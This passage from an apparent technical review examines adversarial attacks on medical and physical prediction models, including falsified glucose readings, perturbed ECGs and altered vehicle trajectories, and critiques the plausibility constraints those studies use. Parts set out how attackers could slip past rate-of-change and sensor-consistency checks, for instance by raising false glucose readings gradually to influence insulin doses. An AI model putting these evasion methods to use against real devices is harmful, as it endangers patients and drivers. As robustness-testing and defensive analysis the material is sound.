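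They don't report the search settings. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same glucose limits, used beam search with brute-force ranking, a width of 5 and a depth of 2. If the 2024 search had the same depth, it could make at most two edits to each input.

### Results by patient

Before the attack, the seven models had an average RMSE of about 18.3 mg/dL, and the worst was around 21. The attack raised every model's error, and raised it more under the after-meal limits. Elnawawy and colleagues plot the new errors but don't give the numbers in the text.

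For each patient, they also counted how often the attack produced a high prediction when the patient's glucose was normal or low. The table shows the patients with the lowest and highest success rates.

| Actual glucose | Patient | Fasting limits | After-meal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Patient 2 (lowest) | 67.4% | 44.2% |
| Normal | Patient 5 (highest) | 100% | 97.9% |
| Low | Patient 3 (lowest) | 72.4% | 28.0% |
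| Low | Patient 5 (highest) | 100% | 100% |

The after-meal limits caused larger errors but fewer successful attacks. The higher threshold explains both, because it puts the false readings further from the true ones and also means the prediction must rise further to count as high.

Some of the fasting successes may have been ordinary forecasting errors. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 18.3 mg/dL. If a patient's glucose is going to be 115, the model will predict more than 125 about 29% of the time without any attack. Elnawawy and colleagues don't say how often the models made this mistake on the original readings, so a reader can't subtract those errors from the attack's successes.

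A prediction just over 125 mg/dL is also unlikely to lead to a dangerous dose. A prediction of 130 counts as a successful attack, but it is within the usual clinical target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL. The after-meal results are therefore more worrying.

Elnawawy and colleagues warn of a potentially fatal overdose, but they measured only glucose predictions, not the insulin doses that would follow. Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, tested the effect on doses in the laboratory. They placed a commercial monitor in a stream of glucose solution and adjusted the concentration to match the glucose level of a simulated patient. The monitor's readings went to OpenAPS, an open-source program that calculates insulin doses. When a phone app replaced the true readings with higher ones, their average error rose from 3.6% to 18.8%, and OpenAPS suggested more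 insulin. The attack did not involve a search or target a prediction model.

### Why some patients were harder to attack

Elnawawy and colleagues suggest that some patients have a richer history, which produces a more robust model. The amount of data can't explain much of the difference in robustness, since every patient contributed about the same number of samples.

The follow-up study *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to the six OhioT1DM patients from 2018 and compared how much of each patient's original record was in the normal range. Patient 2 had one of the two highest ratios of normal to abnormal readings among the 12 patients. A personal model trained on such a record may learn that high glucose soon falls, so a false high reading would raise its forecast less.

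This doesn't explain patient 3, whose low readings were the hardest to turn into high predictions. The follow-up study placed patient 3 in the more vulnerable group. The 2024 study doesn't say how many low readings each patient had. If patient 3 had only a few, the 28.0% could partly reflect chance.

The search may also have caused some of the failures. Under the after-meal limits, URET could raise a reading as high as 499, yet more than half of patient 2's normal readings didn't produce a prediction above 180. The model may have given more weight to readings that the search didn't change. If the search stopped after two edits, a longer one might have succeeded.

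### Are the false readings plausible?

The lower limits reflect the attacker's goal and have little to do with physiology. A glucose level of 90 mg/dL is healthy, but the constraints forbid it as a false reading because it is too low to serve that goal. Every edited reading must therefore be high.

The upper limit may be too high. Monitors can report only a certain range, and a reading outside it would be an obvious sign of tampering. *Fuzzy Fault Detection and Band-Conditioned Data Quality Assessment for Sensor Streams* (Gaitán-Guerrero, Martínez-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) gives a nominal range of 39 to 400 mg/dL for Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3, and *The impact of Ramadan fasting on glucose variability in type 2 diabetes* gives 40 to 400 for Medtronic's iPro2. If the Enlite sensors in OhioT1DM have a similar ceiling, the attack could use about 100 values that the monitor would never send.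 The 499 in the dataset might be a finger-prick measurement.

The biggest problem is the missing limit on change over time. Suppose the last true reading is 90 and the first false one, five minutes later, is 180. The apparent rate of change is

(180 − 90) / 5 = 18 mg/dL per minute

Gaitán-Guerrero and colleagues, who assess the quality of recorded glucose data, say that consecutive readings taken five minutes apart differ by at most about 10 mg/dL, or 2 mg/dL per minute. They begin to doubt a reading at that rate of change and treat it as fully implausible at 4 mg/dL per minute. The lower rate isn't a hard limit, because in *Accuracy and Safety of Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Adults*, about 9% of the monitor's readings were rising or falling faster than that.

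Many monitors also display an arrow for the direction and speed of glucose change, which gives another comparison. According to the Brazilian Diabetes Society's position statement, *Using trend arrows in continuous glucose monitoring systems for insulin adjustment*, the steepest upward arrow on Dexcom monitors and Medtronic's 640G means a rise of more than 90 mg/dL in 30 minutes, or 3 mg/dL per minute. *Accuracy and reliability of a continuous glucose monitoring system* reports an average fall of 1.3 mg/dL per minute early in an insulin tolerance test, which uses insulin to lower glucose.

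| Change | Rate in mg/dL per minute |
|---|---|
| Average fall early in an insulin tolerance test | 1.3 |
| Gaitán-Guerrero and colleagues begin to doubt a reading | 2 |
| Steepest upward arrow begins | 3 |
| Gaitán-Guerrero and colleagues treat a reading as fully implausible | 4 |
| False rise from 90 to 125 in five minutes | 7 |
| False rise from 90 to 180 in five minutes | 18 |
| False rise from 60 to 180 in five minutes | 24 |

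Even the smallest permitted rise from 90 is well above the rate that Gaitán-Guerrero and colleagues consider fully implausible. Monitors also smooth their readings, typically over 5 to 15 minutes according to Bird and colleagues, which makes a sudden jump even less believable.

The false readings could also contradict the rest of the record. The attacker can't change finger-prick measurements, so a record might show 92 mg/dL from a finger prick and 210 mg/dL from the monitor at the same moment. Monitors rarely make errors that large. In the Dexcom study, at least about 88% of readings were within 20% or 20 mg/dL of the reference measurement, even when glucose was changing fast. A steep rise with no recorded meal should also look suspicious, although patients do forget to record meals.

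### Would an app reject an impossible jump?

An attack that produces impossible readings can still succeed if the app accepts them. Real sensors produce them too. On one day of the recording that Gaitán-Guerrero and colleagues studied, a faulty sensor's readings alternated between roughly 90 and 200 mg/dL within minutes. An app that tolerates such faults might well accept manipulated readings. In Bird and colleagues' test, the attack briefly lapsed several times and let the true readings through, which caused sudden drops in the recorded glucose. OpenAPS still suggested more insulin than it did without the attack.

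Some medical systems check for unexpected measurements. *Space GlucoseControl system for blood glucose control in intensive care patients* describes a hospital program that predicts a patient's glucose and warns staff when a measurement falls outside the predicted range. It gave this warning for 1,176 of 29,575 measurements (4%), about half of them unexpectedly low and half unexpectedly high. Tests on a stand-in model can't show whether DreaMed Advisor Pro has a similar check.

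Whether a rate-of-change check catches false readings also depends on which readings it compares. Gaitán-Guerrero and colleagues calculate the rate of change between a reading and each of its two neighbours, and use the smaller of the two. This catches a single false spike, which is far from both neighbours. But if the readings jump from 90 to 180 and stay there, the first false reading matches the one after it and passes. The newest reading always passes, because the method assumes that the next reading will be the same. These choices are reasonable for assessing old recordings, but a live check would need to compare each new reading with the one before it.

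Adding a rate limit to the existing URET settings wouldn't work, because the attack would have no feasible example to start with. At 4 mg/dL per minute, a reading of 90 can rise to at most 110 in five minutes, which is below both lower limits. A better test would let the readings take any value the monitor can report, limit the change between them, and use 125 or 180 only to decide whether the prediction counts as high.

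### What a model that repeats the last reading would score

Glucose forecasts depend heavily on recent glucose readings. Some models, such as the one in *Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, use nothing else. If an attacker changes a patient's glucose reading to 200, a high forecast may be the correct response to that input.

A persistence forecast, which predicts that glucose will stay at its latest reading, is the simplest check for this. Under the after-meal limits, an attacker who changes the latest reading to 181 gets a prediction of 181, which counts as high. The attack succeeds every time, although a persistence forecast has no learned weakness to exploit. The success rates against the model for patient 5, 97.9% and 100%, are almost exactly what this forecast would produce.

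A success rate near 100% is therefore expected for a model that relies on its sensor readings. Patient 2's 44.2% is unusual, because that model often predicted a level below 180 even after URET had inserted readings of 180 or more. This is not necessarily good, because if the readings were real, such low predictions could leave the patient without enough insulin.

The model may be responding correctly to the readings it receives, as with the loan applicant whose status changed to "unemployed". False glucose readings are still dangerous because the patient may receive insulin based on them. Protecting the readings would address the cause, while retraining the model to ignore high readings could harm patients whose glucose really is high.

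A second baseline would replace the same readings with a fixed value, such as 200, to show how much URET's search contributes. If its success rate were close to URET's, the attack would depend on false data and hardly at all on the choice of values. Elnawawy and colleagues report neither baseline.

It would also help to measure how strongly the prediction reacts:

G = (change in prediction) / (change in reading)

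For a persistence forecast, G is exactly 1. A model with a G far above 1 turns a small false change into a large error, which is closer to the weakness that image attacks exploit. Consider a forecast that extends the latest trend in a straight line. If the last two readings are both 90, it predicts 90. If an attacker raises the latest to 105, the forecast continues the rise of 15 for another six readings and reaches

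105 + 6 × 15 = 195

A change of 15 raised the prediction by 105, so G is 7. The false rise is 3 mg/dL per minute, which is fast but possible.

### Gradual and less conspicuous attacks

A limit on the rate of change is easy to write:

|x′ₜ − x′ₜ₋₁| ≤ ρ × Δ

Here x′ₜ is the reading the app receives at time t, ρ is the fastest plausible rate of change and Δ is the time between readings. The limit would slow an attack on a persistence forecast but not stop it. If the patient's true glucose stays at 90 mg/dL, false readings need 45 minutes to climb to 180 mg/dL at 2 mg/dL per minute, or 30 minutes at 3 mg/dL per minute. Elnawawy and colleagues' attacker can alter the readings for a period of time, so a gradual rise fits their scenario.

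URET's search would have to change, though. Raising one reading in the middle of a series can break the limit with both the reading before it and the one after, so most single edits would be invalid. A transformation that adds a steady slope to several readings would avoid this. A live attacker also can't revise readings the app has already received, and has to choose each false value before knowing the patient's next true one.

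A gradual attack could affect treatment before the readings are high. The Brazilian Diabetes Society supports using trend arrows to adjust insulin doses for many patients, and the arrows depend on the change in glucose over the previous 15 minutes. Three false readings, each 15 mg/dL above the last, would raise the reported glucose from 90 to 135 mg/dL, a rate of 3 mg/dL per minute, which is the threshold for the steepest arrow.

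Studies of similar attacks usually keep them inconspicuous in other ways. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy and colleagues also ran PGD on the glucose model and let it move each reading by at most 20 mg/dL from its true value. This cap still allows one reading to be 20 too high and the next 20 too low, a false change of 8 mg/dL per minute. It also conflicts with the lower limits, which they describe as keeping the attacks clinically plausible. A true reading of 90 can rise only to 110, which is still below those limits, so the attack can't change it if both rules apply.

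Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022) attacked a safety monitor, a model that checks whether an insulin command is dangerous, in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*. They kept the changes small, reasoning that existing change detectors would miss them, but set no limit on the rate of change. In one example, a tiny change to the inputs switched the monitor's output from "unsafe" with 93% confidence to "safe" with almost 100% confidence. A persistence forecast could never change so much in response to a tiny input change, so this example is much stronger evidence of a weakness in the model than a high forecast after a high reading.

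An attacker can also adapt to the alarms. *KnowSafe* (2023) simulates an attacker that pauses whenever the next step would trigger one. A safety system that predicted only one step ahead failed to prevent harm in 5,026 of 6,545 hazardous cases. The simulated patients' glucose rose as high as about 255 mg/dL and fell as low as about 44. *ReLUSyn* (2021) describes a similar attack on a neural network that calculates insulin doses from the last 37 glucose readings and insulin values, about three hours of data. The attacker tries to make the network recommend repeated doses just under the permitted maximum.

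*GlucOS* (2024) describes an attack that uses only accurate glucose readings. An attacker who serves the patient food, for example in a restaurant, could choose the amount of carbohydrate so that the resulting readings mislead the prediction model. The sensor and its wireless link work correctly, and no limit based on physiology would reject the readings, because they reflect real changes in the patient's body.

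## Plausible heart signals, vital signs and physical motion

A glucose monitor reports one number every few minutes, so limiting the change between readings rules out many impossible series. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity hundreds of times per second, and doctors read it by the shape and spacing of its waves. An attack can keep every ECG sample within range and still create a wave that no heart produces.

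### Smoothing the change to an ECG

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, ran into this problem when they used PGD to attack a neural network that sorts recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. The altered recordings contained small square waves, probably because of the sign function in PGD's formula. Each step moves every sample up or down by the same amount, so the changes to many samples end up at one of the two limits, +ε or −ε, and the perturbation jumps between them.

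Their solution was to optimise a perturbation that passes through a smoothing step before it reaches the ECG:

x′ = x + (1/5) Σ (θ ∗ Kᵢ)

Here θ is the raw perturbation and each Kᵢ is a set of bell-shaped weights. The operation ∗ replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, and the five sets of weights span 5 to 19 samples. With simpler weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, a jump in θ from −10, −10 to +10, +10 becomes −10, −5, +5, +10. Averaging values within the limit ε can't produce a value outside it. PGD calculates its gradient through the averaging, so its updates don't favour jumps that the smoothing would remove.

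The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had originally classified correctly. Two specialists then compared 250 pairs of original and altered recordings and judged, on average, that both recordings belonged to the same class in 246.5 pairs, so the altered recordings had kept their medical meaning. In a separate test, the specialists correctly picked out the altered recording in a pair 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% with the smoothed attack. Guessing would have scored 50%, so they could probably still see some difference in the smoothed recordings, although Han and colleagues call them indistinguishable from real ones.

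*ECGadv* (2019) also found that smoothness matched people's sense of similarity between ECG curves better than L2 distance did. Three cardiologists gave every altered recording the same diagnosis as the original, possibly because most of the changes fell in the valleys between waves, while cardiologists judge rhythm by the intervals between peaks.

### SCAR's limits on voltage, frequency and smoothness

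Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, look for a single perturbation that works when added to any patient's ECG. They argue that the usual limit of about 10 microvolts is too tight for this, because heartbeats vary so much between people. SCAR allows changes 10 to 20 times larger but restricts their form:

- The perturbation can reach 0.1 millivolts (mV) on the limb leads and the first chest lead, and 0.2 mV on the other chest leads.
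- Its frequencies must stay below 15 Hz.
- A smoothing window of 25 samples, about 50 milliseconds, removes abrupt changes.

At each step, SCAR filters and smooths the gradient, moves the perturbation in the resulting direction and clips it to the voltage limits. The comparison method calculates a perturbation without the frequency and smoothness rules, then filters, smooths and clips it once at the end. The table shows how often each method changed the prediction. All the perturbations came from a convolutional neural network (CNN) trained on the PTB-XL dataset, and the later rows show how well they transfer.

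| Dataset and model | Filtered at the end | SCAR |
|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, original CNN | 80.27% | 82.46% |
| PTB-XL, ResNet | 16.60% | 58.09% |
| PTB-XL, hybrid transformer | 34.78% | 30.95% |
| CPSC2018, CNN | 25.26% | 29.20% |
| Chapman-Shaoxing, CNN | 31.12% | 35.38% |

Enforcing the limits during the search made a large difference only on ResNet. In the other comparisons, the two methods differed by no more than about four percentage points, and SCAR did worse in one of them. This advantage is much smaller than the one repair had over filtering on loan records, probably because a finished perturbation is still usable after smoothing, whereas filtering discards invalid records entirely.

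It's also unclear how many of SCAR's successes are errors by the model. Of the successful attacks, 90.2% produced a diagnosis of myocardial infarction (heart attack). Jia and Liao attribute this to a forged rise in the ST segment, the stretch after each heartbeat's main spike. Such a rise is a recognised sign of a heart attack, so if the altered ECG does show one, the model has read it correctly, as with the false glucose readings.

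The forgery may not work on every patient, though, because Jia and Liao describe no step that aligns the perturbation with each person's heartbeat. Beats are 1 second apart at 60 beats per minute and 0.8 seconds apart at 75, so a bump timed to follow each beat of the first patient would soon land between the beats of the second. A cardiologist might then dismiss the bump, and the model's diagnosis would be a real mistake. Jia and Liao say that cardiologists found changes below 0.2 mV plausible, but give no figures. Blind readings of their altered ECGs, like the readings Han and colleagues collected, would settle the question.

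### Perturbing a learned representation

Instead of listing limits, a tester can train a model on real ECGs and let it define what is plausible. Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, use an autoencoder, which has two parts. The encoder compresses an ECG into a list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds an ECG from that list. PGD changes the list instead of the signal:

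x′ = Dec(Enc(x) + δ)

The decoder has learned to generate children's ECGs, so a small change to the list it decodes should produce another realistic ECG, whereas changing the raw signal directly may not.

Yang and colleagues built the method to improve training, and their evidence for its realism is indirect. They trained a model to detect weak pumping by the heart's left ventricle, using only 10% of their training data. For patients with pacemakers, the model's AUROC was 0.64 with ordinary training. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random affected patient above a random unaffected one, so guessing scores 0.5.) It rose to 0.68 when they added examples made by perturbing the signal, and to 0.73 with examples made by perturbing the list. This is consistent with the list method producing more realistic examples, although more useful training examples aren't necessarily more realistic.

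The attack maximises the classification loss minus a term d, which is meant to keep the new ECG close to the original. But d is the cosine similarity between the two signals, which is highest when they match, so taken literally the formula rewards a less similar ECG. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so an ECG with doubled voltages would count as identical to the original.

Autoencoders rarely rebuild a signal perfectly, so the prediction may change even when δ is zero. A tester using this method as an attack should therefore use the rebuilt ECG as the baseline and count only the prediction changes that δ adds. Rare patterns are especially at risk of distortion. For example, ECGs from patients with pacemakers made up only 2.2% of the training data, and a decoder may redraw them to look more like other patients' ECGs.

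### Real heartbeats in a false order

*ConformalShift* (Vashagh and Vashagh, 2026) changes only the order in which heartbeats reach a monitor. Checking voltage, frequency or shape against limits cannot detect this, because each beat's waveform is authentic.

The monitor adds a safety net to an ordinary classifier. Instead of one label per beat, it returns every label c that satisfies

1 − p_c ≤ q_c

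where p_c is the classifier's probability for that label and q_c is an adjustable threshold. A ventricular beat (an abnormal beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers) might get a probability of only 9%, so the classifier calls it normal. With a threshold of 0.92 or so, the monitor still includes "ventricular" in its answer. This rescued between 63% and 77% of the ventricular beats that the classifiers missed.

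The thresholds change as verified diagnoses of earlier beats come in. If the monitor's answer left out the correct label, that label's threshold rises by 0.072. If the answer included it, the threshold falls by 0.008. Delaying the diagnosis of one missed ventricular beat therefore lowers the threshold as much as bringing forward the diagnoses of nine correct ones. The attacker searches for an order of the preceding 16 or 24 beats that lowers the ventricular threshold just before a chosen beat, and can move each beat by at most 4 or 8 places. In one example, the monitor would include the ventricular label only if the threshold was at least 0.9064. The attack lowered the threshold from 0.9592 to 0.8804, and the monitor dropped the label.

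On recordings set aside for confirmation, the attack hid 4 of 6 eligible beats from one model and 6 of 10 from another. Random reorderings under the same limits succeeded 4.4% and 12.0% of the time, so the search helped. With so few beats, the success rates are very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the first model runs from 30% to 90%. Halving the attack's permitted movement from 8 places to 4 reduced its successes to 1 in 6. On a second dataset, the attack hid 5 of 15 beats from each model.

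This attack would be harder to carry out on a live patient. The search uses the target beat's score, but the attacker has to start reordering up to 24 beats before the target occurs. The attacker would therefore have to predict the target or delay the whole stream by about 20 seconds, at 75 beats per minute. In the experiment, each verified diagnosis also arrives within about five beats, far sooner than a physician could provide it. Timestamps that the attacker can't alter would expose the false order.

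### Medical rules for a questionnaire

The plausibility of a patient record depends on whether its values make sense together for one person. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, Liu (2025) attacked a system that chooses which health question to ask next and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. Liu wrote 247 rules and applied them in layers. The first layer limits each measurement to a range. The next compares correlations between features with their expected values. A third contains conditional rules, such as that a pregnant person must be female and aged 15 to 50. A solver then repairs records that break a rule, changing them as little as possible.

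The range for systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, has a ceiling that depends on age:

| Age | Highest permitted systolic pressure |
|---|---|
| Under 60 | 140 mmHg |
| 60 to 79 | 150 mmHg |
| 80 and over | 160 mmHg |

A reading of 140 is a common threshold for diagnosing or treating high blood pressure, and the higher ceilings resemble the looser treatment targets some doctors use for older patients. They aren't physiological limits, and many people with untreated or poorly controlled blood pressure exceed them. The rules treat a reading of 165 in a 50-year-old as impossible, and the repair would presumably lower it to 140, removing a warning sign that a mortality model should use. Liu's own appendix contradicts the ceilings by scaling blood pressure from 80 to 200 and describing a rise from 120 to 144 as a plausible effect of stress.

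Some of the other rules also wrongly treat a tendency as a law. One requires a person with diabetes to have raised glucose, although treatment is meant to lower it. Another requires anyone with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to have smoked or worked with harmful substances, which isn't true of every patient. The repairs can be odd too. When an attack changed a 25-year-old's body mass index from 35 to 18, the framework rejected this as sudden weight loss and set the value to 22.5. But an index of 18 is possible at that age, and if the objection is to the speed of the change, a fall to 22.5 is hardly better.

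The blood pressure and glucose rules can't have affected the results, because neither measurement is among the 50 features in the experiment. Those features are mostly survey answers, such as whether the person has trouble walking a quarter of a mile.

Liu reports a 97.6% success rate in generating clinically plausible samples, but this is the share of experimental configurations (41 of 42), not samples, that passed the first range check. Each configuration was one attack method at one strength. After repair, 40 of the 42 complied fully. The attacks' average success rates, from 33% to 65%, are also hard to interpret because they combine seven strengths. The strongest method's success rate ranged from 36.5% to 91.1% across these strengths. Features run from −1 to 1, so the greatest strength, 2.0, lets an attack move any feature across its entire range.

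### Records that pass every range check

Liu's correlation rule requires the correlation between two features to stay within a tolerance τ of its expected value:

|ρ(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρ_expected| < τ

A correlation check can't test a single record, because correlation is a property of a set of records. One pregnant man among a thousand ordinary patients would barely change the correlation between pregnancy and sex, so the set would pass despite containing an impossible record.

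Checking one record requires a different calculation, and the Mahalanobis distance is a standard choice. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9, and x and y are a record's values in standard deviations from the average. The squared distance is

D² = (x² − 2 × 0.9xy + y²) / (1 − 0.9²)

A record with both values at +2 has D² = 0.8 / 0.19 ≈ 4.2, which is unremarkable. A record with +2 and −2 has D² = 15.2 / 0.19 = 80, which is extremely unlikely if the data follow a bell curve. A check on each feature alone would treat the two records identically.

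*Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (Flek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that exploits this blind spot. It replaces some of a record's features with values drawn at random from each feature's distribution in the dataset. It tries up to 100 such draws and stops when the model's prediction changes. The correlations between the replaced features shrink towards zero, but each feature's overall distribution stays almost the same, so range checks find nothing and even a comparison of histograms would find little.

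One of their six targets predicts deaths in intensive care from 153 features, including systolic and diastolic blood pressure. Drawing each feature independently could give a patient a systolic pressure of 95 and a diastolic pressure of 105. Both values occur in intensive care, but diastolic pressure is the low point of the cycle, so it can't be higher than systolic. The inputs also include breathing rate, the volume of each breath and the volume per minute. At 15 breaths per minute of half a litre each, the volume per minute should be about 7.5 litres, so a draw of 14 would contradict the other two values.

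Here too, a changed prediction may be correct for the new values, for example if a dying patient's record now contains other people's blood pressure, temperature and oxygen flow. Flek and colleagues mainly want to train networks on these records so that they rely more on how features relate.

The examples include both physical laws and tendencies, which call for different treatment. Conservation of energy fixes the relation between a particle's mass and the momentum of its decay products, so any violation beyond measurement error is impossible. A symptom only tends to accompany a diagnosis, so a strict rule based on that link will reject real patients.

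### Limits on acceleration and steering

Physics gives firmer limits for vehicles. A self-driving car predicts where nearby vehicles will go from their recent positions, and an attacker could drive in a way that misleads it. Suppose that the car records positions p every 0.1 seconds and that no vehicle can accelerate or brake at more than 8 m/s². Acceleration is approximately the second difference of position divided by the square of the time step, so every three consecutive positions must satisfy

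|pₜ₊₁ − 2pₜ + pₜ₋₁| ≤ 8 × 0.1² = 0.08 m

A vehicle moving at a steady 10 m/s and sampled every 0.1 seconds passes through 0, 1 and 2 metres, so the second difference of its positions is zero. If an attack moves the middle position to 1.5 metres, the second difference becomes 0 − 3 + 2 = −1 metre, which implies braking at 100 m/s². Moving one position by e changes the second difference there by 2e, so under an acceleration limit of 8 m/s², the attack can shift a single point on this path by only 4 centimetres.

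*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens without such a check. The researchers attacked Trajectron++, a popular prediction model, using 1,024 left turns that 16 people made in a driving simulator. The attacks could move each position by at most 0.9 metres, which keeps a typical car in its lane. The table shows the results of attacks designed to maximise the average prediction error.

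| What the attack could change | Average prediction error | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Positions, with limits from the dataset | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Acceleration and steering | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Acceleration and steering, with the future path also limited | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² |

The attacks on positions required an average acceleration of about five times gravity and turns with a radius of less than 5 centimetres. Limits taken from the dataset hardly helped. Schumann and colleagues suspect the limits were too loose because the recordings include several crashes with extreme values.

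Their alternative edits the driver's controls and calculates the positions from them. With speed v, heading θ, acceleration a and curvature κ (how sharply the vehicle turns), one time step is

v′ = v + aΔt

θ′ = θ + vκΔt

x′ = x + v′ cos(θ′)Δt

y′ = y + v′ sin(θ′)Δt

The attack can change each acceleration by up to 2 m/s² and each curvature by up to 0.05 per metre. A constant change of 2 m/s² moves the vehicle 0.02 metres from its original position after one step, 0.06 after two and 0.9 after nine. The attack can therefore still reach the full 0.9 metres, but only gradually.

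Limiting acceleration and curvature separately can still allow physically impossible motion, because sideways acceleration is speed squared times curvature. At 20 m/s, the permitted change in curvature alone adds 20 m/s² of sideways acceleration, more than ordinary tyres can deliver. This probably didn't matter for these left turns, where the average curvature hardly changed, but a motorway test would need a joint limit.

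The last row of the table addresses a flaw in how most attacks measure error. They alter a vehicle's past path but compare the prediction with its original future. If the altered past leaves the vehicle unable to make its left turn, a correct prediction that it won't turn is counted as an error. Schumann and colleagues therefore alter the future path as well, keeping it close to the original. The error drops from 1.030 to 0.250 metres, so much of the earlier error may have come from comparing predictions with a future that no longer applied.

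They also designed an attack in which the other vehicle later hits the self-driving car while the model predicts a safe path. When they edited the controls, the attack produced a collision course in about 72% of cases. But the past positions moved by no more than about 7 centimetres on average, and the predictions stayed close to the originals. The model had almost no information about what the driver would do next, so this result may reflect the limits of prediction more than a weakness in Trajectron++.

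Feasible attacks can still make predictions much less accurate. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, applied the same kind of attack to recordings from German roundabouts, with a limit of 0.25 metres. Trajectron++'s average error rose from 0.116 to 4.989 metres. The error of ADAPT, which was less accurate without an attack, rose only from 0.537 to 0.655 metres.

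### Why the sampling rate matters

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DTP-Attack*, argue that explicit motion limits hinder the search and that a path close enough to the original will be realistic anyway. Their attack starts from a random path that already misleads the model. It then alternates between steps that keep about the same distance from the original path and steps that move closer to it, accepting a step only if the path still misleads the model. The attack needs no gradients or probabilities. After the search, the path must also pass a check against a vehicle model to count as a success. The attack made vehicles appear to turn, speed up or slow down in 41% to 81% of cases.

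This seems to conflict with the finding that small shifts in position imply impossible accelerations, but the two studies sample at different rates. Li and colleagues' data have a position every 0.5 seconds. The same cap of 8 m/s² then allows a second difference of

8 × 0.5² = 2 m

which is 25 times looser. On a steady path, a single position can move by a whole metre. They put their average perturbations at 0.12 to 0.45 metres in the attacks that maximise prediction error, so many of those would pass easily. At ten positions per second, a lone shift of 0.45 metres would imply 90 m/s². Closeness is therefore a reasonable substitute for physics only when the samples are far apart, and a car whose sensors update more often could reject paths that look feasible in this test.

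### Sensors that share a process equation

Industrial plants have equations that link several sensors. For a water tank with a base area A, the change in level h depends on the flows in and out:

A(hₜ₊₁ − hₜ) = (q_in − q_out)Δt

If a tank has a base of 2 m², an inflow of 0.010 m³ per second and an outflow of 0.004 m³ per second, its level should rise by 3 centimetres in 10 seconds. An attacker who wants to hide an overflow could report a constant level. Every reading would be in range and none would change too quickly, but the readings would violate the equation relating level to flow.

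The check needs a tolerance for noise, which an attacker can exploit. With a tolerance of 1 centimetre per 10 seconds, the false level could rise by 2 centimetres instead of 3 every 10 seconds and be 6 centimetres too low after a minute. Checking the total change over a longer period would catch this. An attacker who also controls a flow sensor could make all the readings satisfy the equation, and the check would then offer no protection. The linear relations that Nishad and colleagues learned from a water treatment plant have the same weakness.

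### What each kind of constraint misses

| Constraint | Impossible or false input that can pass | Real input that it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Diastolic pressure above systolic | A systolic pressure of 165, under Liu's ceilings |
| Rate of change | A constant water level while the tank fills | A vehicle's sudden stop in a crash |
| Correlation | A small violation of an exact equation | A patient with an unusual combination of symptoms |
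| Learned distribution | A familiar-looking ECG that no heart produced | A rare rhythm, or an ECG from a patient with a pacemaker |
| Physical model | A false level with flow readings altered to match | A skidding car, or a tank with a leak |

Exact equations are the strictest of these constraints, but they depend on assumptions. The vehicle model, for example, assumes that a car travels in the direction it is pointing, which is false in a skid. Correlations and learned distributions can cover fields with no known equations, though they also reject some genuine but unusual cases. A tester can combine the two approaches by enforcing equations strictly and using correlations and distributions only to flag records for review.

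A recording of the same patient from a week earlier could pass all five checks, and so could ConformalShift's reordered heartbeats. Only the timing of these inputs is false, and no rule about plausible values can detect that. For such cases, Han and colleagues recommended a guarantee that nobody has tampered with the data since the device recorded it.

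## Scoring robustness without being misled

A tester summarizes thousands of altered records as a few percentages, and the same attack run can produce quite different ones. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 network records correctly. An attack on all 1,000 makes it mislabel 450 of those 900. The attack also changes the model's label on 30 of the other 100, of which 20 become correct and 10 change to a different wrong label.

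| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Robust accuracy, attacking every record | (450 + 20) / 1,000 | 47% |
| Robust accuracy, attacking only the 900 | 450 / 1,000 | 45% |
| Attack success rate, new errors among the 900 | 450 / 900 | 50% |
| Attack success rate, all errors after the attack | (450 + 80) / 1,000 | 53% |
| Misclassification rate | (450 + 30) / 1,000 | 48% |

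Silva and colleagues use "misclassification rate" to mean the share of predictions that the attack changes. This measure doesn't require the correct labels, but it counts the 20 predictions that the attack corrected as damage.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) attacks only the inputs that the model initially gets right, which is now common practice. The measures are then linked:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

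If a model has 90% clean accuracy and the attack fools it on half of the inputs it classifies correctly, its robust accuracy is 0.90 × 0.50 = 45%. A model with 50% clean accuracy that the attack fools on 10% of those inputs also scores 45%, so robust accuracy alone can't distinguish an accurate but fragile model from an inaccurate but stable one.

A tester who knows only the 90% and 47% accuracies might estimate the success rate from the drop, as 43 / 90 ≈ 48%. The true rate is 50%, because the 20 corrections offset 20 of the new errors. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that when the original clean images were unavailable, this effect led to an average underestimate of about 3 percentage points across 36 image models and 19 attacks.

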